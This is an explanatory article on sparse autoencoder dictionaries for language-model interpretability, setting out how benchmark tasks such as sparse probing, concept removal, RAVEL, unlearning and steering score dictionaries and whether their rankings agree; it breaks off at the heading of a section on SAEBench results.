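# Do different downstream tasks agree on which sparse dictionaries are best?

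## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for tests to agree about them

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that approximates the internal activity of a neural network, usually a language model, by adding up a few directions at a time. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or female names. They have trained hundreds of these dictionaries, most of them using a type of network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They grade them on practical tasks: classifying text, removing a concept, removing hazardous knowledge from a model, steering what a model writes, or changing one fact about a city without changing the others. A dictionary that does well on one task may not do well on another. How similarly the tasks rank dictionaries matters to anyone choosing one, and it bears on whether "a good dictionary" describes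 one property or several.

### Why researchers decompose a model's activity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that later layers use as input. The list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and thousands in larger models. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

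The usual explanation is superposition. A vector of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent features with many more directions if they are only nearly at right angles, and the interference stays small as long as few of those features occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained on artificial features. It judged that superposition is likely to occur in real models too, but that the detailed geometry is much less likely to carry over.

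Superposition is probably not the whole explanation. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. A dictionary can in principle undo superposition, but it cannot separate features that the model has merged in this way. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

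### How a sparse autoencoder works

On the superposition account, an activation vector *x* is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions in which most of the weights are zero. An SAE learns the directions and the rule for the weights together, from a large sample of activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the benchmark suite that most SAE studies now use, write the basic form as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

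$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). This gives *h*, a list with one entry for each latent. A latent is one item of the dictionary. It consists of an encoder rule for when it fires and a direction, which is one column of the decoder matrix $W_D$. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction and sums the results to get the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.

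The loss is the sum of a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by a coefficient λ. With λ at zero, the SAE could use all its latents on every token. As λ rises, training favors leaving most of them at zero. Training also holds the decoder's columns at a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate.

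This loss has no term for meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is not the same as recovering the structure actually present in the model.

### L0, width and architecture

In nearly every comparison, the properties that distinguish SAEs include L0 and width. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at target L0 values from 20 to 640. At the largest width and an L0 of 40, roughly one latent in 1,600 is active on a typical token.

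Architecture means the design and training rule. The basic ReLU SAE penalizes the size of the latents' values as well as their number, so the values come out too small. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, below which it stays at zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents on each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply this limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

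*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of several nested dictionaries trained at once. The smallest dictionary is the first block of latents, and each larger one adds the next block. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss sums their errors. This pushes broad concepts into the early latents and lets the later ones specialise.

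### What reconstruction and sparsity miss

For some time researchers compared SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed at a given L0. One measure of this is the squared error itself. A more telling one is the reconstruction score, also called loss recovered, for which the researcher swaps the SAE's approximation into the running model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

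$$\text{score} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when the activation is all zeros. If those losses were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score would be 7.6/8.0, or 0.95.

A dictionary can do very well by this standard and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could have a separate latent for every activation vector the model produces. It would reconstruct all of them perfectly while explaining nothing.

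Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for female names and another for the name Lily. Both should fire on "Lily", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the general one comes to mean "female names except Lily", a change called feature absorption. Reconstruction need not suffer, since the Lily direction can also carry the general meaning. Bussmann and colleagues describe two related distortions. In feature splitting, a general concept such as punctuation breaks up into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In composition, "red" and "triangle" fuse into a single latent for red triangles. Greater width creates more opportunities for all three. Larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often perform worse on downstream tasks.

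### The missing answer key

Nobody has a list of the feature directions a language model uses, since finding them is the dictionary's purpose. This rules out the natural remedy, which would be to compare a dictionary with the model's real features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) define the goal by that comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, where the dictionary should contain a direction close to every feature direction the network uses.

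*SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activation vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features, so a researcher can count how many of them an SAE has found. Results on artificial data give reason not to trust the training objective. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, with 128 known features, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50, even though a larger K lets an SAE use more dictionary entries in each reconstruction. It is uncertain how much of this transfers to language models, because the artificial features follow rules that their designers chose.

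Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work on a real model. They tried the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a mixture of signals, including reading through latents by hand.

The automated interpretability score replaces the human reader with a language model. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, the model is given passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. A language-model judge then receives that description and 14 new passages in shuffled order: ten random ones, two on which the latent fires most strongly, and two sampled with a preference for strong firing. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier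 used a stricter variant, the correlation between predicted and actual firing strength. On that measure, a latent described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55.

The accuracy version is easy to run on a large scale, but a judge can score high on it without using any information about the latent, which leaves little room for higher scores. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" is right on at least ten of 14, or 71%. The score also has not separated architectures well. And it covers only what makes a latent fire, which is one part of what people want from a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues also wanted people to be able to describe how changing a latent affects the rest of the network, and wanted the latents together to account for much of what the layer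 does.

### Why researchers turned to tasks

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that, without an ideal measure, it made sense to test dictionaries on the properties practitioners care about. Their suite includes sparse probing (classifying a concept from a few latents), RAVEL (editing one attribute of an entity) and unlearning of hazardous biology knowledge. It also includes spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which both switch latents off and measure how classifiers' accuracy changes. Other studies add steering, which uses a latent's direction to push generated text towards a concept.

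These tasks may not reward the same thing. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of latents that encode which language a text is in. Someone building a multilingual search engine wants to remove that information so that a French query can find a German page, while someone who wants to control a model's output language needs to strengthen it. Tasks also disagree in small comparisons. On Pythia-160M, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a TopK baseline scored best on sparse probing, by a margin that appeared slight, while one of the paper's new designs beat TopK on targeted probe perturbation. With only a handful of dictionaries and a slight margin, this could easily be chance, so answering the question requires larger panels (a panel is the set of dictionaries that a study compares) and a way to measure agreement.

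### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Scores from different tasks have different scales, so studies usually compare rankings. They rank the dictionaries from best to worst on each task and compute how similar the rankings are, commonly with Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Both coefficients equal +1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and both average 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

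For *n* dictionaries without ties, where *d* is the difference between a dictionary's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's tau works with pairs of dictionaries. If *C* is the number of pairs that both tasks put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Take four dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Rank on one task | Rank on the other | d | d² |
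|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the tasks disagree about A and B and about C and D, and agree about the other four, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Because rho and tau can differ this much on the same pair of rankings, a rho from one study should not be compared directly with a tau from another. Tau is easier to interpret. As Abdi (2007) explains in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, it is the probability that two randomly chosen items come in the same order on both lists, minus the probability that they come in different orders. Here that is two thirds minus one third. Rho gives extra weight to large differences in rank. If the other task had ranked the dictionaries 1, 4, 2, 3, tau would still be 0.33 but rho would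 drop to 0.4.

Small panels can produce high coefficients by chance. Four dictionaries can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tasks agree perfectly one time in 24. Abdi lists the tau for every order, and nine of the 24 have a tau at least as high as the 0.33 in the example. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of tau is 0.49 with four items and 0.13 with 30, the number of dictionaries per setting in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which compares interpretability with steering. The true spread is probably somewhat wider, since panels tend to contain several closely related versions of the same architecture.

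Ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores. If three dictionaries score 0.841, 0.842 and 0.843 on a task, their order may be little more than measurement error, yet it counts as much as an order with wide gaps. Measured agreement therefore depends a good deal on which dictionaries are in the panel. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed rho between rankings from different metrics and got 0.44 for a panel of very different SAEs but only 0.08 for a panel of similar ones.

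### Agreement and general quality

No study appears to have correlated scores on probing, concept removal, unlearning, steering and RAVEL across a single set of dictionaries. Existing studies each cover only some of these tasks. They bear on whether the tasks rank dictionaries similarly, and on whether we could learn anything from the tasks' agreement or disagreement about a general quality factor, a single property that would raise a dictionary's scores on all the tasks.

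A high correlation between two tasks' scores does not necessarily mean that the tasks agree on anything beyond sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their evaluations correlate strongly with sparsity. If two tasks both gave their best scores at an L0 near 100, their scores would correlate across dictionaries of mixed L0 even if the tasks had nothing else in common, and the correlation would vanish among dictionaries of equal L0. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because random error in either score pulls the coefficient towards zero.

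## How each task turns a dictionary into a score

Whether two tasks rank dictionaries alike depends partly on how each task uses them. Sparse probing uses only the latents' values. The other tasks use the dictionary to change an activation vector, then measure the effect on a classifier or on the language model's output. The settings below for the SAEBench tasks, which include spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), are those of Karvonen and colleagues unless otherwise noted. Steering comes from a separate benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

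### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal activations. An ordinary probe can use the whole activation vector, but a *k*-sparse probe can use only *k* of the dictionary's latents. It therefore does well only if a few latents carry most of the information. For example, if a dictionary has a latent that fires on French and little else, a probe can recognise French text from that latent alone.

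SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. They cover the profession of the person in a short biography, the product category and sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a document, the programming language of code from GitHub, and the subject of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off at 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also dropped the first 150 characters of each code sample, a rough way to exclude licence headers. They encoded every token with the SAE and averaged each latent's value across each text. Taking the maximum instead gave slightly lower accuracy.

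The next step is to choose the latents. Let $T_1$ be the training texts that have the property, $T_0$ those that lack it, and $h_{j,i}$ the average value of latent *i* on text *j*. The rule ranks latents by the difference between their two means:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} h_{j,i} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} h_{j,i}\right|$$

A logistic regression takes the *k* latents with the largest differences as input, and the score is its accuracy on the test texts, averaged over the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used *k* = 1, 2 and 5 and based most of their analysis on *k* = 1.

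This rule is fast, and earlier work had found it about as good as more complicated ones, but it can miss the best latent. Suppose one latent has a value of 10 on 60% of the texts with the property and on 30% of the others, so its means are 6 and 3, a difference of 3. Another latent has a value of 1 on every text with the property and 0 on the others, a difference of 1. The rule picks the first latent, which classifies 65% of a balanced test set correctly, even though the second would classify every text correctly. When *k* is 1, the score therefore measures the latent that the rule picks, which is usually but not necessarily the best in the dictionary.

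The value of *k* also matters for dictionaries with feature splitting. When a concept is split across several latents, a probe with one latent misses much of it, while a probe with five can combine them.

The larger variant, sae-probes, has 113 datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected them for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether probes on SAE latents beat ordinary probes, not to compare SAEs with each other. Some of the tasks are hard for any probe, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. SAEBench's maintainers added the collection after the original paper came out.

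Kantamneni and colleagues also chose latents by mean difference, but other parts of their procedure differ. They used only the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text, and they allowed texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Their logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. They chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation from ten values, so the outcome depends less on one arbitrary setting. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The SAEBench version also reports accuracy.

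Averaging activations over tokens could favour different latents than using only the last token. A latent that fires on individual French words has a high average over a French text, but it may well not fire on the final full stop. A latent that does fire on the full stop must reflect something the model has carried forward from earlier in the text.

### Changing an activation through the dictionary

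The remaining tasks also need the decoder. Write $h_a$ for the value of latent *a* on some token and $d_a$ for its direction. Suppose a researcher gives every latent in a set *S* a new value $h'_a$, decodes the result, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The activation becomes

$$x' = x + \sum_{a\in S}(h'_a - h_a)\,d_a$$

The edit changes only the chosen directions and keeps everything else, including the dictionary's reconstruction error. SCR and TPP make this edit by setting the chosen latents to zero. Unlearning uses negative values, and steering uses large positive ones. RAVEL copies in the latents' values for another entity and, importantly, leaves out the reconstruction error.

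A latent may detect a concept well and still be useless for editing if its decoder direction is wrong. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE with about 16,000 latents, so that each latent fired as before but had an unrelated direction. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed (0.858 before, 0.857 after) and the sae-probes result stayed at 0.881, so a probing score alone is no evidence about the decoder. But SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290.

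### Spurious correlation removal

SCR grew out of SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A classifier trained on skewed data may rely on a cue that has nothing to do with its task. In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that influence the classifier, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and switches them off. Marks and colleagues found that this made the classifier generalise better.

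A person cannot inspect every dictionary in a benchmark of hundreds, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge. They gave it the texts that activated a latent most strongly and the output words that the latent made more likely, and it rated how related the latent was to each concept from 0 to 4. Its agreement with hand labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also tended to rate related latents as unrelated.

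They also tried a faster method that selects the latents with a second classifier, trained to detect the unwanted cue, instead of a judge. SAEBench uses this method. It requires labels for the cue, which a person doing SHIFT by inspection would not need, but it avoids a judge's mistakes.

One of the benchmark's examples uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The biased training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a linear classifier trained on it can use gender, profession or both. The balanced test set contains all four combinations, so a classifier that relied entirely on gender would get half of the biographies right.

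To find the latents for gender, the researcher trains a separate probe that predicts gender, with weight vector *P*, and computes an attribution score for each latent:

$$I_a = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar h_a^{\text{pos}} - \bar h_a^{\text{neg}})$$

The first factor is how far the latent's direction moves the gender probe's output. The second is the difference between the latent's mean values on the two genders. A latent that fires equally often and equally strongly for both genders gets a score of zero, even if its direction lines up with the probe. The researcher sets the *N* latents with the largest absolute scores to zero, using absolute scores because evidence for "male" and evidence for "female" must both be removed.

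Chanin says latents are chosen only by the difference in mean values. If so, the decoder would not affect which latents are chosen, but it would still determine how switching one off affects the classifier.

The last step is to test the original biased classifier on the balanced set again:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. If these are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, the score is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4, so the ablation has closed 40% of the gap. The score is lower if gender information remains or if ablating the latents also removed information about profession. It is negative if the ablation reduces the classifier's accuracy.

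Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable across pairs of professions. But if the biased classifier was already nearly as good as the oracle, the gap is small, so a trivial change in accuracy causes a large change in the score.

The benchmark has eight pairs of classes but only two unwanted cues. In the biographies, the cue is gender, and the pairs are professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. In the Amazon reviews, the cue is sentiment, and the classifier has to tell apart product categories such as books and CDs. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with *N* from 5 to 500 and presented the results for 20, which is few enough latents for a person to reasonably look through.

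### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that a researcher can deliberately correlate, and few datasets have them. The 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues introduced TPP to avoid this requirement. TPP works with any set of texts sorted into several classes.

SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories, including musical instruments and electronics. For each class, the researcher trains a probe to tell it from a mixture of the others, then uses the attribution formula above to choose *N* latents. TPP chooses the latents with the highest signed scores, while SCR chooses those with the highest absolute scores. Removing the dentist latents in TPP therefore leaves in place any latent that counts as evidence against "dentist".

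The researcher then switches off each class's latents in turn and tests every probe. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class *j* and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy with the latents for class *i* switched off. The score is the average loss of accuracy on the intended class minus the average loss on the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

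With five classes, there are five intended effects and 20 side effects. If removing a class's own latents lowers its probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points on average and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points, the score is 0.13. The published formula reverses the two accuracies in each bracket, which would make a successful result negative. The published scores are positive, so the version here matches them. The 2024 paper took the maximum over pairs of classes, so its result depended on the most extreme pair, while SAEBench takes the mean.

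TPP has no equivalent of SCR's oracle, so a TPP score of 0.13 means 13 percentage points of accuracy, while an SCR score of 0.13 means 13% of a gap that varies between pairs of classes.

Both tasks zero out latents because Karvonen and colleagues considered this a stricter test than pushing a model towards a concept. If a dozen latents carry the same concept, pushing hard on one can still change the model's behaviour, but zeroing one leaves eleven in place and may barely affect the classifier. A high score requires a small group of latents that holds nearly all of one concept and little of the others.

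### RAVEL

RAVEL measures whether one fact about an entity can change while other facts stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it to compare several interpretability methods, including an SAE. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities alone it has 3,552 entities, six attributes and 150 prompt templates.

The basic operation is an interchange intervention. The model reads a prompt that asks, for example, which country Paris is in. Separately, it reads a sentence about Tokyo. The researcher copies some of the internal values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and lets the model finish the first prompt. If it now answers "Japan", the copied values carried the country. The researcher then makes the same swap in a prompt that asks which language people in Paris speak. If the model still answers "French", the values carried the country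 without the language.

Suppose the researcher has chosen latents for attribute *A*. Let $m(B; E, E')$ be the model's answer about attribute *B* of entity *E* after copying those latents from *E′*, let $B_E$ be the true value of *B* for *E*, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attributes. The sub-scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\,m(A; E, E') = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

$$\text{Isolation}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Pr\big[\,m(B; E, E') = B_E\,\big]$$

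$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Isolation}(A)\big)$$

SAEBench's RAVEL score, called disentangle, is the average of two sub-scores, cause and isolation. Chanin defines the sub-scores differently, treating isolation as the combined score, but Chanin's numbers fit the definitions here. For one widely used SAE, cause was 0.676, isolation 0.736 and disentangle 0.706, which is the average of the other two.

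A swap that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and, if the model knows the facts, an isolation score near 1, so its average is about 0.5. A dictionary that scores 0.6 is therefore only a little better than no intervention. Copying everything tends to produce a high cause score and a low isolation score. When Huang and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector in Llama 2 7B, the average was about 0.4.

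SAEBench uses fewer attributes than the original: the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model's own answers are most accurate. If a name spans several tokens, the swap applies only to the last one.

The choice of latents also differs. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute and kept the latents with large weights. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask, which has one adjustable number $m_i$ for every latent in the dictionary. During training, the new latent values are a blend:

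$$h' = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big)\odot h^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m/T)\odot h^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The temperature *T* starts at 1, when a latent can take a mix of its Paris and Tokyo values. *T* then falls to 0.0001, which forces almost every entry of the mask to 0 or 1, so almost every latent is either swapped or left alone. Training adjusts the mask to make the model give Tokyo's answer on the target attribute and Paris's answer on the others. Half of the 7,000 training examples are for the first goal and half are for the second. The score is computed on a separate 3,000 examples.

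The mask selects latents by their effect on the model's answers and has no fixed limit on how many it can select. A dictionary that spreads "country" over 60 latents can therefore still score well, provided those latents have little to do with language or continent. As a result, RAVEL penalizes split concepts less than SCR or TPP does with 20 latents.

Karvonen and colleagues leave out the reconstruction error here because adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. The model therefore works from the dictionary's approximation of "Paris", with or without a swap. Huang and colleagues had warned that the larger an SAE's reconstruction error, the less faithful such a test is to the original model. Poor reconstruction can thus lower the isolation score in SAEBench even if the dictionary separates the attributes well. This probably explains why the SAE with a shuffled decoder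 scored 0.290, well below the 0.5 that doing nothing would score.

No dictionary should be expected to score 1, because a city's country determines its continent. Moving Paris to Japan while keeping it in Europe would require the model to represent two inconsistent facts. In Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods they tried. As a reference point for SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained a set of directions specifically for the task, along with a mask, and these scored 0.87.

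### Unlearning

The unlearning task measures how much hazardous knowledge a researcher can remove using the dictionary without harming the rest of what the model knows. The task comes from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP-bio), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their results suggested that setting biology latents to zero was ineffective and that the values had to be negative, so that the intervention steers the model away from the concept.

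SAEBench chooses latents by how often they fire on two collections of text. The "forget" collection is biology text that accompanies WMDP, and the "retain" collection is from Wikipedia. Each has 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens. SAEBench discards every latent whose firing rate on the retain text exceeds a limit, either 0.001 or 0.01. From the rest, it takes the 10 or 20 latents that fire most often on the forget text. Whenever one of these fires, SAEBench sets its value to −25, −50, −100 or −200. On text where none of them fires, the model runs as usual.

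The researcher tests each SAE at all 16 combinations of two limits, two numbers of latents and four strengths. Each test measures accuracy on WMDP-bio and on four unrelated subjects (US history, geography, computer science and human ageing) from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both question sets include only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so accuracy starts at 100% and a drop is unlikely to come from questions on which the model was guessing.

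Any setting that brings MMLU accuracy down to 0.99 or below is out. The final result is the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the settings that remain. On a scale where higher means more forgetting, that is

$$U = 1 - \min_{s:\;A_{\text{MMLU}}(s) > 0.99} A_{\text{bio}}(s)$$

Because of the cut-off, a small difference between two dictionaries can become a large difference in their scores. A setting that removes all of the biology knowledge but lowers the MMLU score by 1.1% is ignored, while one that removes most of it and lowers the MMLU score by 0.9% counts in full. Taking the best of 16 settings can also raise the score somewhat by luck, since the same questions are used to choose the setting and to report the result.

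The unlearning task is also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use other unlearning tests, but Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one existing test, so the score depends on a single subject. It also depends on only 10 or 20 latents out of thousands. According to Chanin, the task requires an instruction-tuned model, while the rest of SAEBench uses base models.

### Steering

If a latent fires on mentions of baseball, adding its direction to the model's activations should make the model write about baseball. For latent *f*, Wu and colleagues make this change:

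$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the latent's unit-length decoder direction, $m_f$ is the highest value the latent reaches on ordinary text, and α is the steering factor. Using $m_f$ scales the push to each latent's range, because a push of 50 is very large for a latent that never exceeds 5 but modest for one that often reaches 80.

Clamping instead sets the latent to a fixed value *c* on every token, which amounts to adding $(c - h_f)\,d_f$. The two methods are the same on tokens where the latent is inactive, but clamping adds less where the latent is already active.

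The model then answers ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca-Eval while under the influence of the latent. A language-model judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (*C*), how well it follows the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give a score of 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent and helpful answer with nothing about baseball therefore scores 0, as does a stream of baseball words that ignores the instruction.

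The steering factor has to be strong enough to bring in the concept without ruining the answer. Wu and colleagues sample ten instructions for each concept and try 14 factors on each instruction, generating up to 128 tokens per answer. They pick the factor that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. This split keeps a factor that did well by luck from inflating the result, a safeguard the unlearning procedure lacks.

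AxBench compares SAEs as a method with other ways to control a model, such as prompting and fine-tuning. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* adapts the procedure to compare one SAE with another. It randomly samples 100 latents from each SAE, uses six steering factors, and divides the ten instructions in the same way. The SAE's score is an average over these latents.

As a result, this version of steering tests each dictionary on its own list of concepts, while the other tasks use the same concepts for every dictionary, such as French, gender or the country Paris is in. Many of the latents drawn from one dictionary might represent single words, which are easy to work into any answer, while those drawn from another might represent abstract patterns in legal reasoning. Some of the difference between their scores would then come from the concepts.

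The score also depends on the latent's description, because the judge can check only for the concept described. If a latent is described as "sports" but actually stands for baseball statistics, steering that successfully moves the text towards statistics may get a low concept rating. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated descriptions, and they attribute the poor results of SAEs partly to the quality of those descriptions.

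Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this with SAEs from Gemma Scope, the same public collection that Wu and colleagues used. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by comparing where each latent fired with where each tag applied. From the latents that passed a check for influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. They also clamped the latents and chose the strength separately for each one. The steering scores came close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored far above SAEs in AxBench. Because they selected the best latents by two criteria and also changed the intervention, the gain cannot all be due to better descriptions. The result shows how much a steering score depends on choices made after the dictionary is finished.

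### Where the designs overlap

The table lists the main differences. "Labels" means that the selection of latents uses examples marked as having or lacking the concept.

| Task | Part of the dictionary | Latents at a time | What happens to them | Concepts | How latents are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Encoder | 1, 2 or 5 | Read only | 35 tasks | Labels |
| sae-probes | Encoder | 1 to 16 in most uses | Read only | 113 tasks | Labels |
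| SCR | Both | 5 to 500, usually 10 or 20 | Switched off | Gender and sentiment | Labels |
| TPP | Both | 5 to 500, usually 10 or 20 | Switched off | 10 classes | Labels |
| RAVEL | Both | No fixed limit | Swapped | 6 attributes | Mask trained on known answers |
| Unlearning | Both | 10 or 20 | Set to negative values | Hazardous biology | Firing rates on two kinds of text |
| Steering | Decoder, with the encoder setting the scale | 1 | Amplified | 100 per dictionary, different for each | At random, without labels |

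Based on design alone, the two probing tests should agree best. They use the same part of the dictionary and the same rule for finding latents, and differ mainly in their texts and in how they fit the probe. SCR and TPP should agree next best, since they share datasets and an attribution formula, and both switch latents off. But they test different concepts. A dictionary could have excellent latents for professions and product categories, which would help it on TPP, but spread gender over hundreds of latents, which would hurt it on SCR.

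Probing with one latent should agree to some extent with SCR and TPP, because all three limit the number of latents, which puts dictionaries that split or absorb common concepts at a disadvantage. RAVEL and TPP both reward an intended effect and penalize side effects, but whether their rankings agree is harder to predict. RAVEL's mask can include several latents that a concept is split across, and poor reconstruction lowers its score. If dictionaries differ a lot in reconstruction, the reconstruction penalty could be enough to make the two rankings differ.

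Unlearning and steering both push a running model far along decoder directions, though in opposite senses, and both penalise damage to the rest of its behaviour. But the unlearning score depends on a handful of latents for one subject, while the steering score averages over latents picked at random. A dictionary with good biology latents and many useless ones would do well on unlearning and badly on steering.

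Probing and steering are the two tasks with the least in common. Probing uses the encoder and looks for the best latent for a given concept, whereas steering uses the decoder and takes whatever latents the sample contains. Wu and colleagues found some direct evidence that detecting a concept and producing it are separate abilities. When they used labelled examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept, the average detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

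## SAEBench: which of 200 dictionaries won on which task

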